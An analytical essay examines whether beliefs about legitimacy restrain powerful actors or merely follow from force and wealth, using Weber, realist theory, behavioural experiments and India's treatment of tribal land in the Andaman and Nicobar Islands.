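# Whether legitimacy norms constrain power or only reflect it

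## The question and its terms

People who hold power usually claim to hold it rightfully, and they often leave alone the property of others who could not defend it. Social theorists have disagreed about why since at least the nineteenth century. One tradition holds that beliefs about what is rightful shape what the powerful do: a ruler holds back partly because he thinks that taking would be wrong, or because the people he relies on think so. The other holds that such beliefs follow from force and wealth. On this view, rulers respect what it is in their interest to respect, and claims about rights come afterward. The dispute appears in sociology, international relations, legal history and Marxist theory, and it matters most where one party has become far stronger than another.

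India's dealings with two of its own islands show the difficulty on a small scale. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, covers about 60 square kilometres and is formally Indian territory. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there, and they defend their isolation with bows and spears. The Indian armed forces could occupy the island in a day, but the navy instead patrols the water to keep other people out. *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*, which India's President issued, bars anyone from coming within five kilometres of the shore (Andaman and Nicobar Gazette, 1956). In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted too close, and the authorities prosecuted no one. M. Sasikumar, a government anthropologist, recommended a "hands-off, eyes-on" approach to the islanders in an interview with The Hindu.

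What stops the Indian state from taking the island? The islanders pay no taxes and sell nothing, and their weapons would not delay an army. Perhaps officials and voters think taking it would be wrong. Perhaps the island is not worth taking, since reefs surround it and it has no natural harbour.

Great Nicobar, further south, is valuable because it is India's closest territory to the Malacca Strait, through which some 94,000 ships pass each year, according to The Indian Express' *As NGT clears Great Nicobar project, a look at its strategic importance*. The government plans a container port, an airport, a power plant and a township there on 166 square kilometres, 84 of them tribal land, according to Hindustan Times' *No final forest nod for Great Nicobar project, govt tells RS*. The local tribal council gave a certificate of no objection in 2022 and then withdrew it. Its members say that in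 January 2026 officials asked them to give up their claims to villages where they had lived before the 2004 tsunami. Buying the land looks difficult, because the council's chairman has said that his people would refuse compensation, according to The Federal's *Great Nicobar mega project sparks tribal outcry over rights, ecology*. In February 2026 India's environmental court, the National Green Tribunal, nonetheless cleared the project for its "strategic importance", in the words of The Federal's *NGT clears Great Nicobar mega infra project citing strategic importance*.

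The same government guards tribal land that it has little use for and presses hard for tribal land that it wants, which seems to support the sceptics about norms. But it pressed by asking for certificates, which a government relying on its strength alone would not have needed.

### Legitimacy, norms and power

Legitimacy here means the belief, among rulers, their staff or the ruled, that a power or a holding is rightful. (Staff is the sociologist Max Weber's word for the people who carry out a ruler's commands, such as officials, soldiers and police.) Whether people hold this belief is a question of fact that interviews and archives can help answer. An observer can study it without deciding whether the belief is correct, which is a question for moral philosophy. Philosophers call the belief descriptive legitimacy and actual rightfulness normative legitimacy, the labels used in the Stanford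 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010).

Scholars who use the descriptive sense differ on whose belief counts. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, locates legitimacy in the individual actor's belief that he ought to obey a rule or an institution. Reus-Smit (2007), in *International Crises of Legitimacy*, holds that it exists only where others recognise it, so a ruler who declares his own acts legitimate but persuades nobody has only made a claim. The definition above also covers a ruler's private conviction, because his own scruples might stop him. The political theorist David Beetham raised a different objection, against Weber. He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their belief in its legitimacy is not enough. This matters in practice because people who hold general standards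 can turn them against a ruler who has appealed to those standards himself.

A norm is an expectation about how people ought to behave that the members of a group share and know they share. Ship's captains avoid the reefs around North Sentinel Island out of prudence, and a captain who hits one has been careless but has wronged nobody. If he lands on the beach, many Indians will think he has done something he ought not to do. Legitimacy is what people grant or refuse when they judge a particular ruler, owner or act by their norms.

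The balance of power here means who can impose what on whom, through force, wealth or the ability to withhold something that the other side needs. (Diplomats often use the phrase more narrowly, for a rough equality among states.) The definition covers only material power, because anyone who wants to know whether beliefs restrain power needs to keep the two apart long enough to compare them. Reus-Smit makes a persuasive, though limited, case for counting legitimacy as a source of power. He starts from Weber, who defined power as the likelihood that someone can carry out his will against resistance, "regardless of the basis on which this probability exists". If the basis can be anything, it can be legitimacy. He argues that someone who rules without legitimacy has to rely on threats, bribes and favours. Threats weaken when the military balance shifts, the bribed expect another payment, and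 sectional interests change.

Reus-Smit's argument also suggests how legitimacy could bind a ruler. If people obey him willingly because they think he is in the right, he may lose some of that obedience when he does something they think is wrong. He must then win them back or use more coercion, and if he can do neither, he loses power.

Two sides are mutually dependent when each would lose something it needs if the other stopped cooperating, though the losses need not be equal. Landlords and tenants depend on each other in this way, as do kings and taxpayers. The case of India and the people of North Sentinel is unusual because they are not mutually dependent, so the most common reason for leaving other people's things alone is absent.

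### Whistles and engines

Something is epiphenomenal when something else produces it and it has no effect of its own. The usual illustration comes from the biologist Thomas Huxley, who argued in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) that the consciousness of animals is a by-product of the working of their bodies, and can no more alter that working than a locomotive's steam whistle can alter its machinery. Part of his evidence was that a frog, he said, hops and swims as well without consciousness as with it. He thought that human consciousness was a by-product too.

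Applied to politics, the claim is that force and wealth determine what the powerful do, and talk of right accompanies their actions without affecting them, as a whistle accompanies an engine. Following Huxley's reasoning about the frog, we can ask whether the powerful would behave any differently if belief in legitimacy were removed and everything else stayed the same.

The more familiar view that legitimacy disguises power is a different claim, because a disguise is useful to rulers. A theorist who holds that rulers cultivate legitimacy because it makes them easier to obey has granted that belief in their legitimacy has an effect, if only in the rulers' favour. That theorist has therefore abandoned the view that legitimacy is a by-product of power with no effects of its own.

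### Origin, effect and persistence

Arguments about norms and power often conflate three claims, any of which can be true without the others. Independence of origin is the claim that a norm arose from something other than power, such as religious conviction or a habit among equals. Independence of effect is the claim that the norm changes behaviour. Independence of persistence is the claim that it outlasts the power behind it.

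Confusion usually comes from inferring what a norm can do now from how it began. Hurd thinks that most social structures, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy, began in coercion or self-interest. But he denies that a land law written by conquerors therefore cannot restrain them, because a rule that people have internalized (one that they follow without weighing whether to) works differently from the threat that first imposed it. It takes less effort to enforce and does not depend on somebody watching.

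The protection of tribal land in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands is an example of a state being constrained by its own rules. The state granted this protection through a presidential decree in 1956 and later through an Act of Parliament, the Forest Rights Act, neither of which the tribes could have obtained by force. Seventy years after the decree, the state has to defend its plans in court under those rules. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a government plea over the Great Nicobar project, told the Calcutta High Court to speed up its hearings and stressed the constitutional importance of protecting the culture of the island's tribes, according to Hindustan Times' *Great Nicobar project* (2026). The court could not have compelled the government by force, since only the government has troops. The effect is real but modest, because the rules have so far only delayed the government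 and the High Court may yet let it have the land. The case doesn't show whether such rules would last without the state's backing, because the state that made them still supports its courts.

### A sum of costs and gains

A simple sum helps to keep the rival claims apart. It comes from no published model; it is an accounting device made for this report, and the numbers in it are invented. A stronger party respects a weaker party's property when

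dependence + resistance + contagion + norm cost > gain from taking.

Dependence is the work, trade and taxes the stronger party would lose if the owners stopped cooperating. Resistance is the harm the owners could do by fighting back, and the trouble that would follow if the stronger party's own staff refused the order. Contagion is the damage done when other owners see the seizure, lose confidence, and stop investing or move their wealth out of reach. Norm cost is the stronger party's reluctance to do wrong, measured by how much gain it would give up to avoid it.

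Suppose the stronger party would gain 100 by taking the owners' property. The left column below gives the costs of taking it in ordinary times. The right column gives the costs when the stronger party no longer needs the owners, and neither they nor its own staff can resist.

| | Ordinary times | No dependence, no resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 60 | 0 |
| Resistance | 30 | 0 |
| Contagion | 25 | 25 |
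| Norm cost | 5 | 5 |
| Total cost | 120 | 30 |
| Gain from taking | 100 | 100 |
| Outcome | property safe | property taken |

In the right-hand column, the property is safe only if the norm cost rises from 5 to more than 75, because contagion adds the other 25.

The left-hand column can mislead anyone studying the question. Without the norm cost, the other three items still come to 115, and the property is just as safe. A norm cost of 5 decides the outcome only when the other items total more than 95 and no more than 100. Outside that range, someone who sincerely respects property and someone who only calculates behave identically. Hurd makes the same point about rules in general. People comply whether they act from fear, interest or belief, so an observer cannot identify the motive from how often they comply. The observer can do so only from cases in which the norm and power favor different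 actions.

The sum makes two simplifications that matter later. First, the norm cost covers only the stronger party's own scruples, and other people's scruples are counted elsewhere. A soldier who refuses to clear a village because he thinks it is theft adds to resistance, so some of that 30 may reflect belief, and anything that removes resistance also removes the effect of his conscience. Second, the sum treats wrongdoing as something a party will do if the gain is large enough. Hurd's account of internalization suggests that someone who has fully absorbed a rule feels no conflict between his interests and his duty, much as most people never work out what they would make by robbing a neighbour. For such a person there is no gain to count. The sum can represent this only as a very high norm cost, which gives the right outcome but misdescribes how he thinks.

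India does not depend on the people of North Sentinel, and they could offer it little resistance, but it also has little to gain there. Even a faint reluctance or a little worry about scandal would be enough to protect the island, so the case alone settles little about whether legitimacy norms constrain power. Great Nicobar is a harder test because the gain there is large.

The thesis that norms are epiphenomenal has two forms, which the sum separates. In the blunt form, the norm cost is always zero, and what looks like scruple is really one of the other three costs. In the subtler form, the norm cost is real but falls when the other three fall. People develop scruples about robbery when it is unprofitable and lose them when it becomes profitable. The blunt form denies that norms have an independent effect, while the subtler form can accept that effect but denies that it persists. The subtler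 form is harder to refute because in ordinary times it predicts exactly what a believer in norms would predict. Even if the norm cost persisted, it might be too small to constrain anyone. With the numbers above, a norm cost that stayed at 5 would still leave the property exposed, and it would have to grow more than fifteenfold to protect it. Had it been 80 from the start, the property would have been safe, so part of the disagreement is about how large the norm cost is.

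Weber held that the powerful and the fortunate need to believe they deserve their position, and that rule is more stable when staff and subjects believe it too. Realists in international relations hold that norms express the interests of the strongest states and give way when those interests change. Constructivists reply that norms help shape what states want. Marx and Engels traced law to the economic relations of a society, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen later restated their view as a claim about why societies have the laws they have. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist, thought rule rests on the consent of the ruled as well as on force, and some Marxist legal writers accept that law can go against the ruling class in particular cases. Critics such as the political scientist James Scott doubt that subordinate people believe in the order they obey. In the debate about advanced AI, the pessimists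 expect respect for property to end once the people who control the machines no longer need anyone else, and their opponents think it could outlast the dependence under which it developed.

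## Weber on why rulers and the fortunate need justification

Max Weber's definition of power covers any means of getting one's way against resistance, so a robber has power over his victim. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined ruling more narrowly. He called it *Herrschaft*, which translators render as domination, authority or "imperative control", and defined it as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. In his example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it dominates them only if its managers can issue orders that the others obey simply because they are orders. He thought domination always involves at least a minimum of willingness to obey, whatever the motive.

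The head of a household can rule alone, but anyone who rules many people normally needs a staff, and Weber's argument about legitimacy is largely about that staff. One of his examples is a Bedouin chief who levies payments on the caravans that pass his stronghold. The merchants may pay because they fear the chief's armed followers. The followers have no such reason to obey him, because together they are stronger than he is.

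Weber lists custom, personal affection, material advantage and devotion to ideals as reasons a ruler's staff obeys. He thought that a staff held by advantage alone is relatively unstable. Rome's Praetorian Guard is an example. According to the historian Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, the guardsmen murdered the emperor Pertinax in AD 193 and then auctioned the throne. Didius Julianus won it by offering each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. About two months later a rival general marched on the city, and the guards abandoned Julianus.

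In everyday life, a ruler's staff obey mostly out of custom and advantage. But Weber held that such motives, even combined, do not make obedience reliable enough to support a system of rule, and that normally the staff also believe in the ruler's legitimacy. He called it "an induction from experience" that every system of authority tries to establish and cultivate this belief. That induction covers only what rulers attempt and leaves open how often they succeed. Still, if rulers of very different kinds all try to justify themselves, they probably benefit from it.

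Rulers justify their rule on different grounds, which Weber sorted into three pure types that real regimes mix. Under legal authority, people obey impersonal rules and owe obedience to an official only within the scope of his office. Under traditional authority, they owe personal loyalty to a chief whose position custom has made sacred, and custom binds the chief too. Under charismatic authority, they follow someone because they believe he has exceptional gifts, as a prophet's disciples do.

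The type of legitimacy a ruler claims affects what his staff can say when they want to refuse an order, which matters to anyone who owns property. A tax official can tell a minister that the law does not allow a seizure, and a retainer can tell his lord that no lord has ever taken that pasture. A prophet's disciples can give neither reason, because followers expect a prophet to replace the old rules.

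Even charisma can fail. In imperial China, Weber wrote, people took defeats, droughts, floods and unlucky signs in the sky as evidence that the emperor lacked the virtue his office required. He then had to do public penance and might even have to abdicate. A comet does not weaken an army or empty a treasury, so if one ever led to an emperor's removal, it did so through people's beliefs. Even if courtiers who already wanted to be rid of him used the comet as a pretext, the pretext could work only if other people took it seriously.

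Weber remarks almost in passing that the legitimacy of authority "has very definite relations to the legitimacy of property". He explains part of the connection in an essay on discipline and charisma, translated by Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills in *From Max Weber* (1946). He writes there that a king who reigns but does not govern has no parliamentary power, yet his mere existence guarantees the legitimacy of the social and property order, because officials carry out decisions in his name. An owner holds his land by a deed that some crown or court recognised. If people come to doubt that the crown had any right to rule, they may also question whether the deeds it recognised are valid.

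Rulers have accepted losses to preserve such beliefs. In Persia, Weber reports, reformers abolished the office of Grand Vizier and put the Shah in personal charge of the ministries. This made him responsible for every abuse and failure of his government, which endangered his subjects' belief in his sacred character. The reform failed, and the Shah gave up direct control when the vizier was brought back to take the blame.

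### The theodicy of good fortune

People who hold land and office under a ruler therefore have a stake in his legitimacy. Weber thought that privileged groups want more than security. They want positions that rest only on power to become "a cosmos of acquired rights", and they want to know that this has sanctified them. He considered this by far the strongest motive for preserving some trace of a founder's charisma in the institutions that outlive him. On Great Nicobar, the certificate that Indian officials wanted from the tribal council would have turned the officials' power into a right of this kind.

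Weber argued that people in many early religions took suffering as a sign that the gods hated the sufferer, and kept him away from sacrifices and feasts. This belief comforted those who were not suffering. "The fortunate is seldom satisfied with the fact of being fortunate," Weber wrote. The fortunate man also needs to know that he deserves what he has, and deserves it in comparison with others. He wants to believe that the less fortunate are getting what they deserve too. Weber counted honour, power, possessions and pleasure as good fortune. He called the beliefs that justify them the theodicy of good fortune, adapting the theological term for a defence of God's justice against the evidence of suffering. Aristocracies usually justify their position with a legend about the special quality of their blood.

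This argument differs from the one about staff, although both explain why a ruler wants to look legitimate. A chief needs his followers to believe in him only while he depends on them. If Weber was right about the fortunate, they want to justify their good fortune to themselves, and that need could persist even if they had no practical reason to seek anyone's approval.

### Switchmen

A sceptic could accept all of this, since beliefs that comfort the fortunate look like products of their fortune, and still say that these beliefs change nothing. Weber conceded part of the point, writing that "Not ideas, but material and ideal interests, directly govern men's conduct." But he added that ideas create images of the world, and that these images have often acted like railway switchmen, determining the track along which interests push the train. Unlike Huxley's whistle, which neither drives nor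 steers the engine, the switchman affects where the train ends up, though he does not drive it.

Weber's own example is salvation. People everywhere have wanted relief from distress, but how they seek it, and so how they live, depends on what they think they need saving from. Those who blame political servitude may hope for a messianic kingdom in this world, and those who dread an endless cycle of rebirth may hope for eternal rest.

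Weber also had comparative evidence. If a group's ideas simply reflected how it made its living, merchants and artisans should have believed similar things everywhere. Weber did find that they tended to share a practical, calculating approach to life. But they practised Taoist magic, Sufi devotion, Buddhist contemplation, Catholic sacraments and Puritan self-discipline, and he thought the religion they adopted went on to shape their conduct. The comparison is only suggestive, because a Puritan merchant and a Taoist one differed in much besides religion, including how much their governments interfered with them. Weber himself called religion only one of the determinants of economic behaviour, and said that economic and political conditions shape religion in turn.

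Applied to property, the image supports a limited claim. A ruler who badly wants revenue will probably get it, but his and his staff's ideas about what is rightful may help decide whether he raises a tax, sells a monopoly or confiscates estates. That choice could matter enormously to the owners of the estates, even though it doesn't reduce his desire for money.

### When a regime can drop the pretence

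Weber did not think rulers always need their subjects' approval. A regime, he wrote, may be so sure of its position that it can "afford to drop even the pretence of a claim to legitimacy". This is possible when the chief and his staff have an obvious common interest against the subjects, and the subjects are helpless. His examples are bodyguards, the Praetorians, and "red" or "white" guards, the armed partisans of revolution and counter-revolution in his last years. Although this is the limiting case of his theory, Weber said it often occurs in practice.

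In the previous section's calculation, the subjects' helplessness removes most of the resistance, and giving the staff a share of the proceeds removes the rest. If the regime can also do without the subjects' work and taxes, only contagion and the ruler's own scruples still protect their property. Weber's argument about staff does not help these subjects, because the staff side with the ruler.

Weber insisted that the bond between chief and staff needs some basis even then, and that a regime works very differently depending on whether that basis is a legal commission, an inherited loyalty or faith in the leader. None of these requires the staff to care about the subjects. A guard can sincerely believe in his commander's right to command and in his own right to plunder. The staff's beliefs restrain a ruler only to the extent that the staff think the subjects' property deserves respect, which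 is probably more likely if their own relatives are among the subjects. Weber also assumed that a ruler of many people needs human staff to carry out his commands, which advanced AI might make untrue.

### What winners believe

Weber presented the theodicy of good fortune as an observation about human needs, without measurements. Experimenters have since given people a small piece of good fortune and asked how they interpreted it.

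In *It's not just how the game is played*, Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019) had people play a card game in which the difference between winning and losing was $5. In the versions that favoured winners, losers had to hand over their strongest cards. The researchers asked the players whether the game was fair and whether skill explained the result. Winners were more likely than losers to call it fair, even when the rules favoured winners most. The Associated Press (2019) reported that most winners thought the game was fair although they knew it was rigged. As redistribution in the game increased, both winners and losers became less likely to call the outcome fair or credit it to skill, and the change was larger among winners.

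Playing a card game for $5 is very different from ruling a kingdom. TheScienceBreaker's *It's not just how the game is played*, an account of the study for general readers, warns against generalising from the game to real inequality. It also speculates that the gap could be wider in life, where unequal chances are harder to see and luck is easier to explain away. The players only gave opinions, which tells us little about what they would have given up to keep a clear conscience.

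The experiment in Kandul and Nikolaychuk's *I win it's fair, you win it's not* (2023) came closer to the position of Weber's ruler, because the prize was power over someone else. Participants played a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. The procedure for choosing the dictator seemed to depend on what participants did but was in effect random. Whether they thought the procedure legitimate depended on the outcome, in a self-serving way.

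### What takers believe

In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) studied people who could take something another person owned, which winners of a game have not done. The figures here come from an early version with 64 participants (Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia, 2010). Students at a private university in Argentina each earned ten tokens by doing small tasks. The researchers then paired them at random as an allocator, who could move tokens between the two piles, and a seller, who chose the price at which both would cash in their tokens. Neither knew what the other had decided.

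The seller could make each token worth $2 for everybody, or make each worth $1 and receive a side payment of $10. If the allocator left him all ten of his tokens, he earned $20 either way. But taking the side payment cut the value of the allocator's ten tokens from $20 to $10, so it was a little like taking a bribe.

Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens, and others could take only two. Neither group knew that the other existed. The first group took six tokens on average, and the second took 1.5. When asked whether they thought their own seller had taken the side payment, those who could take more were 40 percentage points more likely to say yes (p = 0.019). Their estimate of the share of sellers in the room who had taken it was also 20 points higher, even though a correct guess earned $5, but the evidence for this second difference is weaker (p = 0.078). The sellers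 themselves did not differ between the groups. Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia concluded that people think worse of others when doing so makes it easier to take from them.

Later attempts to repeat the result have made it look much less secure. In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019; this Weber is the economist Roberto Weber) found the same gap between the two groups in a larger sample in Switzerland. They also asked observers with nothing to gain what they thought the sellers had done. The allocators who could take a lot agreed with the observers, and both were close to the truth. The allocators who could take little were the biased group, because they thought too well of the sellers. So the chance to take a lot seems to have removed an overly charitable view of the sellers rather than led people to invent faults in them.

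Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, found the opposite pattern among 118 participants in Cologne. Of the allocators who could take little, 86 per cent believed that their seller had chosen the side payment, against 57 per cent of those who could take a lot. The true figure was 80 per cent. Verrina had used more neutral instructions and told allocators their limit from the start, among other changes, and concluded that self-serving beliefs of this kind are sensitive to the setting and hard to capture. The evidence that people exaggerate the faults of those they take from is therefore weak. The evidence that winners think well of the rules under which they won supports Weber more consistently, though it comes from small games.

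### Justification as a licence

Weber's fortunate man needs to feel entitled to what he has, but this need may not restrain him. He can satisfy it by refraining from taking what he is not entitled to, or by taking it and finding a reason why he was entitled after all. Ging-Jehli and colleagues give the example of a national leader who wants a neighbour's land and finds it easier to justify seizing it if he believes that the neighbour is planning to attack.

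Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia wrote this temptation down as a model. In simplified form, the taker chooses both how much to take and what to believe, so as to maximise

own benefit + w(p) × victim's benefit − k × C(distance between p and the truth).

Here p is how likely he thinks it is that the victim is selfish, and w is how much he cares about the victim, which falls as p rises. C is the discomfort of holding a false belief, which grows as the belief moves further from the truth, and k is how hard he finds it to fool himself. If k is very large, he has to see the victim accurately and his scruples hold, but if k is small, he can easily talk himself out of them. The experimental evidence on how often people behave this way is shaky, but the logic of the model does not depend on it.

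This could change the result of the sum in the previous section. There, a norm cost of 80 is enough to stop a ruler from taking the property of the helpless owners in the right-hand column. If he persuades himself that the owners are traitors and his reluctance halves, the total falls to 65, with contagion still at 25, and he takes the property. He may feel no worse about it than an honest judge collecting a fine.

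Rulers probably find this sort of thing hard to believe mostly because of other people, such as officials who have met the owners, judges who ask for evidence, and relatives who married into the other side. A ruler whose guards share his interests hears less from people like that. Weber's limiting case therefore removes the need to persuade the subjects and probably also makes it easier for the ruler to persuade himself.

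### Beetham, Barker and the charge of circularity

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), Beetham objects that Weber reduced legitimacy to whatever people can be brought to believe. By that standard, a government with a skilful propaganda ministry could be as legitimate as one that kept its promises. Weber did invite the objection. He suspected that Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, might have been a very sophisticated swindler, but still discussed him alongside heroes, prophets and saviours because he thought sociologists must abstain from value judgments. Beetham instead judges legitimacy by whether power conforms to established rules, whether people can justify those rules from beliefs shared by rulers and ruled, and whether the subordinate party shows its consent. On his account, a president who secretly rigged his election lacks legitimacy even if most citizens believe he won.

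Beetham's objection bears on whether norms constrain power, because if rulers can produce belief on demand, legitimacy follows whoever controls the schools and newspapers and can't hold a ruler back. A Weberian can reply that a belief with a disreputable origin may still affect conduct, which is what interests a sociologist, and that a claim to rule usually contains a test the ruler may fail. A Chinese emperor who claimed the favour of Heaven, for example, could not easily explain away a flood. This reply seems right to me, but it concedes to Beetham that the restraint comes from the standard contained in the belief, and that a belief with no such standard would restrain nobody.

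Other critics think the theory is circular because it explains soldiers' obedience by their belief that the ruler is legitimate, then treats their obedience as evidence of that belief. But Weber warned that people may fake loyalty for opportunistic reasons, obey out of self-interest, or submit because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative, so he did not treat obedience as proof of belief. His three types of authority also allow predictions. Officials under legal authority should balk at a plainly unlawful order, and a prophet's followers should drift away when his miracles stop. If officials carried out unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones, a Weberian would have to admit that their belief in legality had no effect on their obedience.

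In *Legitimating Identities* (2001), the British political theorist Rodney Barker treated legitimation as something rulers do, mainly for themselves and their staff and much less for ordinary subjects. On this view, Weber's account holds even if most subjects privately consider their rulers illegitimate, and whether they do has long been disputed. Barker's argument also helps explain why some regimes still hold ceremonies inside the palace after they have stopped justifying themselves to the public.

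Weber's account is less reassuring for property owners. Rulers who justify themselves mainly to their own circle are judging their own case, like winners at a card table, and the people whose land they want have no part in the judgment.

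## The realist case that norms follow power

In 416 BC, 38 ships landed more than 3,000 soldiers on Melos, a small island in the Aegean. The island's rulers complained to the Athenian envoys that they had come "to be judges in your own cause". The Athenian historian Thucydides set out the exchange in his account of the war between Athens and Sparta (translated by Richard Crawley, hosted by Fordham University). Realists, who explain politics among states by power and interest, often treat the exchange as the first clear statement of their view.

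The Athenian envoys declined to discuss justice with the Melians. They would not claim that defeating Persia had earned Athens its empire, or that Melos had wronged them, because nobody would believe it. Questions of right, they said, arise only between sides of roughly equal strength. Otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They offered to let the Melians keep their land if Melos submitted and paid tribute. Athens preferred this to a siege because it wanted to rule the island "without trouble".

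The Melians appealed to Athens's own interest. They said that Athens might fall one day and would then want the weak to be able to appeal to fairness, and that attacking a neutral would frighten other neutrals into becoming enemies. The Athenians replied that their subjects believed any island still independent was either strong or feared, so sparing Melos would look like weakness. In the sum from the first section, contagion therefore counted in favor of taking the island. Melos refused the offer and surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled 500 colonists there.

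Thucydides composed the speeches in his history, so the dialogue is better evidence of an argument than of what anyone said on Melos. The war's end also complicates the realist lesson. The historian Xenophon writes that when Athens lost in 404 BC, its people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians, and Corinth and Thebes urged Sparta to destroy the city. The Spartans refused to enslave a Greek city that had done such service during the Persian invasion, when Greece was in its greatest danger. At Melos, the Athenian envoys had dismissed the claim to credit for that service as a pretence. A realist can reply that Sparta wanted Athens as a counterweight to Thebes, and Xenophon's account does not rule this out.

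### No sword above states

Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, gave an argument for the Athenian position. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." He argued that whoever keeps his side of a bargain first can't be sure the other party will do the same, unless some common power can punish cheating. Without such a power there is no property, and a man has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. Hobbes thought kings lived in this condition with one another.

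Hobbes concluded that because the sovereign's sword creates ownership, a subject's title to his land excludes other subjects but not the sovereign. An owner whose king wants his land is therefore in much the same position as Melos. Yet Hobbes also wrote, in his history of the English Civil War, that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". A king needs soldiers to enforce his rule, so their beliefs matter, as they do in Weber's account.

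The American political scientist John Mearsheimer turned the point about enforcement into a theory of how states behave. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) starts from five assumptions. The first three lines here condense those assumptions, and the last two give their implications for rules.

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state can do others some harm, and no state can be certain what others intend.
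3. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so.
4. Each state therefore tries to become stronger than its rivals, and it will not give up an important advantage for the sake of a rule.
5. So a state keeps a rule when keeping it is cheap, or when a stronger state would make it pay for breaking it.

In his Athens lecture *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, Mearsheimer (2026) compared a threatened state to someone who calls the emergency number and gets no answer.

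This argument relies mainly on fear, which explains why a state won't let a rival get ahead but explains much less about how it treats people too weak to threaten it. The premises allow a state to take from such people, but they do not show that it must. The Athenian envoys at Melos seem to have recognized this difficulty, since they argued that a free Melos endangered their hold on other islands. India could not plausibly make the same claim about North Sentinel.

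### Why states keep most rules

Realists need to explain why states keep most of their agreements most of the time. The American legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner offered an explanation in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), using rational-choice theory, which treats states as choosing whatever best serves their interests. They argued that what looks like obedience to law is usually one of a few kinds of self-interested behavior.

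States that appear to follow a norm may only be acting on interests that happen to coincide. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the American navy captured two fishing boats off Cuba. The Supreme Court held in 1900 that an old custom protected such boats, and ordered the proceeds of their sale returned to the owners, with damages. Goldsmith and Posner doubted that the custom had ever restrained a navy. They argued that warships mostly left fishing boats alone because a load of fish was not worth the trouble, and seized them when there was a military reason to. The judgment is harder for them to explain, because the owners could not force the United States to pay, though the sum was trivial to the American government.

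Compliance may also result from coercion. Venezuela agreed to settle foreign claims against it after British, German and Italian warships blockaded its coast in 1902.

Two states may also cooperate because both gain. Goldsmith and Posner explain the immunity of ambassadors this way, since each state has diplomats in the other's capital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state gains 3 a year while both respect the rule and 1 a year if neither does, and that a state gains 5 in a year when it breaks the rule and the other keeps it. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. Keeping the rule indefinitely is worth 3/(1 − d). Breaking it, after which neither state respects it again, is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the rule is worth at least as much as breaking it when d is at least one half, so a reasonably patient state will respect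 the other's ambassadors even if it doesn't believe it ought to.

Cooperation of this sort protects the weaker state only while it can retaliate by withholding something. If it cannot, the stronger state collects 5 every year instead of 3, and has no reason to keep the rule however patient it is. Goldsmith and Posner also describe coordination, as when ships agree on which side to pass. Nobody gains by breaking that kind of rule.

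Goldsmith and Posner deliberately exclude from a state's interests any wish to comply with the law for its own sake, because a theory that includes such a wish can explain any act of compliance by pointing to it. But they thereby assume from the start that this wish has no effect, so the success of their explanations can't show that it has none. Rosenberg (1990) found similar circular reasoning in the work of Hans Morgenthau, the most influential realist of the early Cold War. Morgenthau held that a nation is not normally engaged in international politics when it signs an extradition treaty or trades goods. Once he had left out everything except security, his claim that statesmen pursue power could hardly turn out to be false.

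### "No independent effect" and "only on the margins"

Mearsheimer writes that institutions, by which he means the rules states negotiate for dealing with one another, have "no independent effect on state behavior", but in the same paragraph he writes that they matter "only on the margins". The second claim is weaker because it allows rules a small effect, which can decide a close case, whereas the first implies that removing a rule while power and interest stayed the same would change nothing.

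Mearsheimer's main example is NATO, the American-led military alliance. He thought that the balance between two superpowers had kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and that the alliance was essentially a tool America used to manage its power. In his view, the Soviet collapse meant that NATO had to disappear or reconstitute itself to fit the new distribution of power. It has since grown from 16 members to 32. Because Mearsheimer allowed for reconstitution and the United States remained by far the strongest member, this growth does not refute him, but it is hard to see what outcome would have. The political scientist John Ruggie objected on historical grounds that American policymakers after 1945 also had institutional aims when they backed the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed them at every turn.

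Most realists hold the weaker view. In *A New U.S. Grand Strategy*, an interview with James Lindsay, the Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt called institutions very important as tools for powerful states, but said they cannot stop those states from doing what they want. He pointed out that institutions did not keep Russia out of Ukraine or the United States out of Iraq. But institutions used as tools still have an effect. The invading governments in both of Walt's examples also thought a great deal was at stake, so the examples don't show that rules fail when less is at stake. Walt (2023), in *Some Rules of Global Politics Matter More Than Others*, accepts that norms are real but stresses the "enormous room for interpretation" they leave.

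Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), described a different pattern, in which rulers profess a norm for centuries but break it whenever their interests require. States profess, for example, that no outsider may dictate another state's domestic arrangements. Yet in 1878 the great powers broke this norm by making equal rights for all religions a condition of recognising Romania's independence. Romania accepted the condition but evaded it by letting Jews become citizens only through individual naturalisation, which it granted to few. Krasner concluded that where rulers hold conflicting norms, force can always decide between them, or in his words, "clubs can always be trump".

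In *Stephen Krasner*, Keohane (2010) doubts that Krasner was much of a realist. In 1976 Krasner proposed that world trade is most open when a single dominant state is rising, but he found this held in only three of the six periods he studied. He later compared power and international rules to two tectonic plates. States make rules that fit the distribution of power, but power then shifts while the rules stay much the same, until the strain causes an earthquake. In the meantime the rules may even alter what states want and how strong they are. Krasner thus concedes that rules have some independence from power, since they persist for a while after the conditions that produced them have changed.

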